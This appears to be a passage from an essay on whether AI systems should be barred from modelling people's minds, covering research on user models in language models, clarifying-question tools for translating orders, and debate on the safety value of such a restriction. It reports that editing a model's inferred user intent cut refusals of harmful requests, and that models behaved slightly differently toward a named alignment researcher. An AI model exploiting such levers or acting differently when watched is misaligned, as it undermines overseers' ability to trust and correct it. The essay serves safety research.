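There is a good case that using a table of counts involves no model of a mind. The table contains nothing about the person speaking, so it gives the same answer whether the speaker is a guard, an inspector or a burglar. It also cannot represent a speaker's mistaken belief about who has the scanner. The designers of Controlled Legal German chose some of their rules by frequency, and it would be strange to say that their grammar models the minds of Swiss legislators.

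The opposing case begins with how the counts were made. Somebody had to judge what a speaker meant before recording a phrase as attaching to the noun, so the table summarises many judgements about intentions. In the rational speech act model, the listener's prior summarises the same sort of information. The table will also often be wrong, and correcting it means adding facts about the site, the job and what gate guards worry about. Anthropic takes this argument to its conclusion in an account of how chatbots acquire their characters, holding that an accurate enough text predictor "must learn to simulate the human-like characters appearing in text".

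If modelling anything that humans partly affect counts as modelling humans, even the table of attachments falls under the restriction, because people produced the sentences. But the restriction allows an approved class, and whether a system belongs in it depends on what the system could do with its information. To manipulate someone, a machine has to predict how that person will respond to something it might do. The table can't help with that, so it belongs in the approved class. A translator that reads the same words differently depending on who is speaking is closer to the limit, and one that can predict what the speaker will overlook is beyond it.

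### What language models represent about their users

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a "user model" as the set of inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small classifier used to predict something about the user from the model's activations. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that several open chatbots contain a user model that probes can detect.

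An accurate probe may not show that a chatbot models its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined probes that many of the same researchers published in 2024, which read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. The probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time, but a classifier that only counted short sequences in the conversation text, without access to the chatbot, scored 92 to 98 percent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these traits, so the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out a user model.

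Probes do much worse on less artificial material. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used two datasets of conversations with study participants. Its probes nearly always beat simple baselines, but scored only about 0.4 out of 1 where some groups were much larger than others.

A model's activations can also contain information that has no effect on its output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the writing style of 1,034 prompts and the name at the end. Probes could identify the name's gender with up to 72 percent accuracy, but the name made no difference to what the models wrote. Probes identified the writing style with accuracy above 97 percent, and the style did change the output. A model can therefore treat two people differently because of how they write, without using any inference about who they are.

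Changing a model's activations and observing its behaviour gives stronger evidence. Holmov, Huang and colleagues did this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent was benign. They compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a copy that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the copy gave the same answers, so the numbers had to carry whatever the model had inferred about the user.

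The researchers then edited the numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing one trait changed 78 percent of the model's answers about it, compared with 13 percent for random edits of the same size. Shifting the user's apparent intent from adversarial to benign reduced the model's refusals of the same harmful requests from 98 percent to 62 percent. Editing the user's apparent gender had no more effect than a random edit.

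The edits were not very precise, since changing one trait also changed 37 percent of the answers about other traits. Intent also lay along nearly the same direction as hostility, trust in AI and tolerance of errors. That direction might represent how dangerous the conversation seems in general rather than what the user specifically intends.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, come closest to studying goals and beliefs. They had models rate, from 0 to 1, how far a user was seeking validation, was seeking information or was right, and trained probes to predict these ratings from the activations of two Llama models. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support generally made the models more flattering, and strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made them less so.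 Cheng and colleagues explicitly do not claim that these assumptions are "beliefs".

They also found a likely reason for the wrong assumptions. They showed people questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance. When the question was addressed to another person, 94 percent thought the asker wanted reassurance or sympathy, but only 58 percent expected this when addressing the same question to an AI. The models' assumptions matched the conversations between humans they had learned from. The same could happen with orders. Someone who tells a human gatekeeper to keep the gate closed relies on the gatekeeper's common sense, but may mean the words more literally when talking to a machine. If so, the most common reading in human speech would be the wrong default for a machine.

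Larger models also form hypotheses about users. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of its activations from well before the reply repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. They traced the Russian replies to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

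Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour instead of activations. They gave Claude models 280 different user identities and found that the models treated well-known AI researchers slightly differently. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, the model's stated confidence that it would do what it had said fell by 5 percentage points. Fewer than 1 percent of the reasoning traces mentioned the user's identity. Nobody has tested whether models also translate the same order into different formulas for different people, but a company that uses a model as a translator should check.

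The evidence is strong enough to show that a general-purpose language model does not satisfy a behaviourist restriction by default, since it represents some facts about its users and acts on them. It is less clear whether the model represents users' intentions or only a general impression of the conversation.

### When the user picks from examples

A translator can also find out what the speaker meant by asking. TiCoder does this for programs by showing the user an example on which the candidates disagree. The same method would work for the gate, where three examples are enough to separate all eight readings:

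| Example | User accepts it | User rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes all day, and the gate stays shut. | The sighting is optional. | The sighting must happen. |
| An inspector without a scanner shows up on the guard's scanner, and the gate opens. | The guard has the scanner. | The inspector has the scanner. |
| The guard uses a scanner to see an inspector who is carrying another one, and the gate stays shut. | The gate may stay shut. | The gate must open. |

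Software can find these examples by comparing formulas, without any information about the user. It needs a list of candidate readings, but a parser with a few stored patterns could supply that. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists being able to question the user as an advantage of AIs that carry out limited tasks, provided they recognise when a situation is ambiguous.

The number of questions grows much more slowly than the number of readings. An instruction with twenty independent yes/no ambiguities has more than a million possible readings, but twenty questions are enough to settle which one is meant. Twenty questions are still too many for someone who wants a gate shut, so the tool has to choose which ones to ask.

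A sensible rule is for the tool to ask the user a question when p × L is greater than q, where p is the chance that the default answer is wrong for this user, L is the loss if it is wrong, and q is the loss from asking. Suppose a question takes half a minute. If a default has a 30 percent chance of being wrong and an error would waste one minute, the expected loss is 0.3 minutes, so the question isn't worth asking. If the chance is 1 percent but an error would waste ten hours, the expected loss is six minutes, so the question is worth asking. The tool can't tell these cases apart by comparing formulas, because p and L depend on what the user wants and cares about.

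Designers could avoid returning to a model of the user's mind by writing a fixed list of things that matter to nearly everyone, such as injuries, blocked exits and large costs, and having the tool ask about those first. This is the kind of general knowledge found on the second level of Arbital's hierarchy. The list will sometimes produce pointless questions and miss things that matter only to this user, and it returns some of the discretion to the designers. But a fixed order also keeps the tool from choosing the example the user is most likely to approve without scrutiny, which a translator that knew the user well could do.

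For the gate, this seems the best arrangement. The user judges single situations, which was the task people did best at in the LTL experiments, and neither the tool nor the executor has to model anyone's mind. It becomes less attractive as orders get more complicated, because more things are worth asking about while the user's patience stays the same.

### Whether the restriction is worth its cost

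Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital entry that the idea might become relevant one day but wasn't worth thinking about until people ran out of more urgent problems. He gave two reasons. He would be shocked if people gave up so much effectiveness for safety, which he thought would require an extremely well-coordinated world where every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. If an AI is under control only as long as it doesn't think about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble another way.

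Kumar and Garrabrant give the best answer to Christiano, though they were not replying to him. They argue that the first advanced systems may well contain ordinary bugs, and that the damage a bug can do depends on what the system knows. In their toy example, a programming error reverses an AI's goal, which would be much worse if the goal was about human preferences than if it was about solving puzzles. An AI that lacks a good model of people is also less able to find the mistakes its overseers will make. This partly answers Christiano's second point. He is right that such an AI would be badly flawed, but the restriction could limit the harm and make the flaw easier to discover.

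They have less to say against his point about cost. They concede that it is unclear how to specify what people want in complex domains without modelling people, and they don't present their arguments as decisive. They also suggest training AI in virtual worlds, where it would be less likely to develop models of humans than if it learned from human text and video. The leading developers have instead trained all their strongest systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

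For some tasks, a controlled language reduces the disadvantage of not modelling minds. The memory-safety proofs needed no model of people once the specification existed, and a gate that responds to badges and buttons needs very little. A separate translator would reduce the disadvantage further, because the builders could keep a capable language model and restrict only the executor. But this compromise is weaker than what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, which was for people, or systems that don't model people, to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones. That rules out a translator that works by modelling the speaker.
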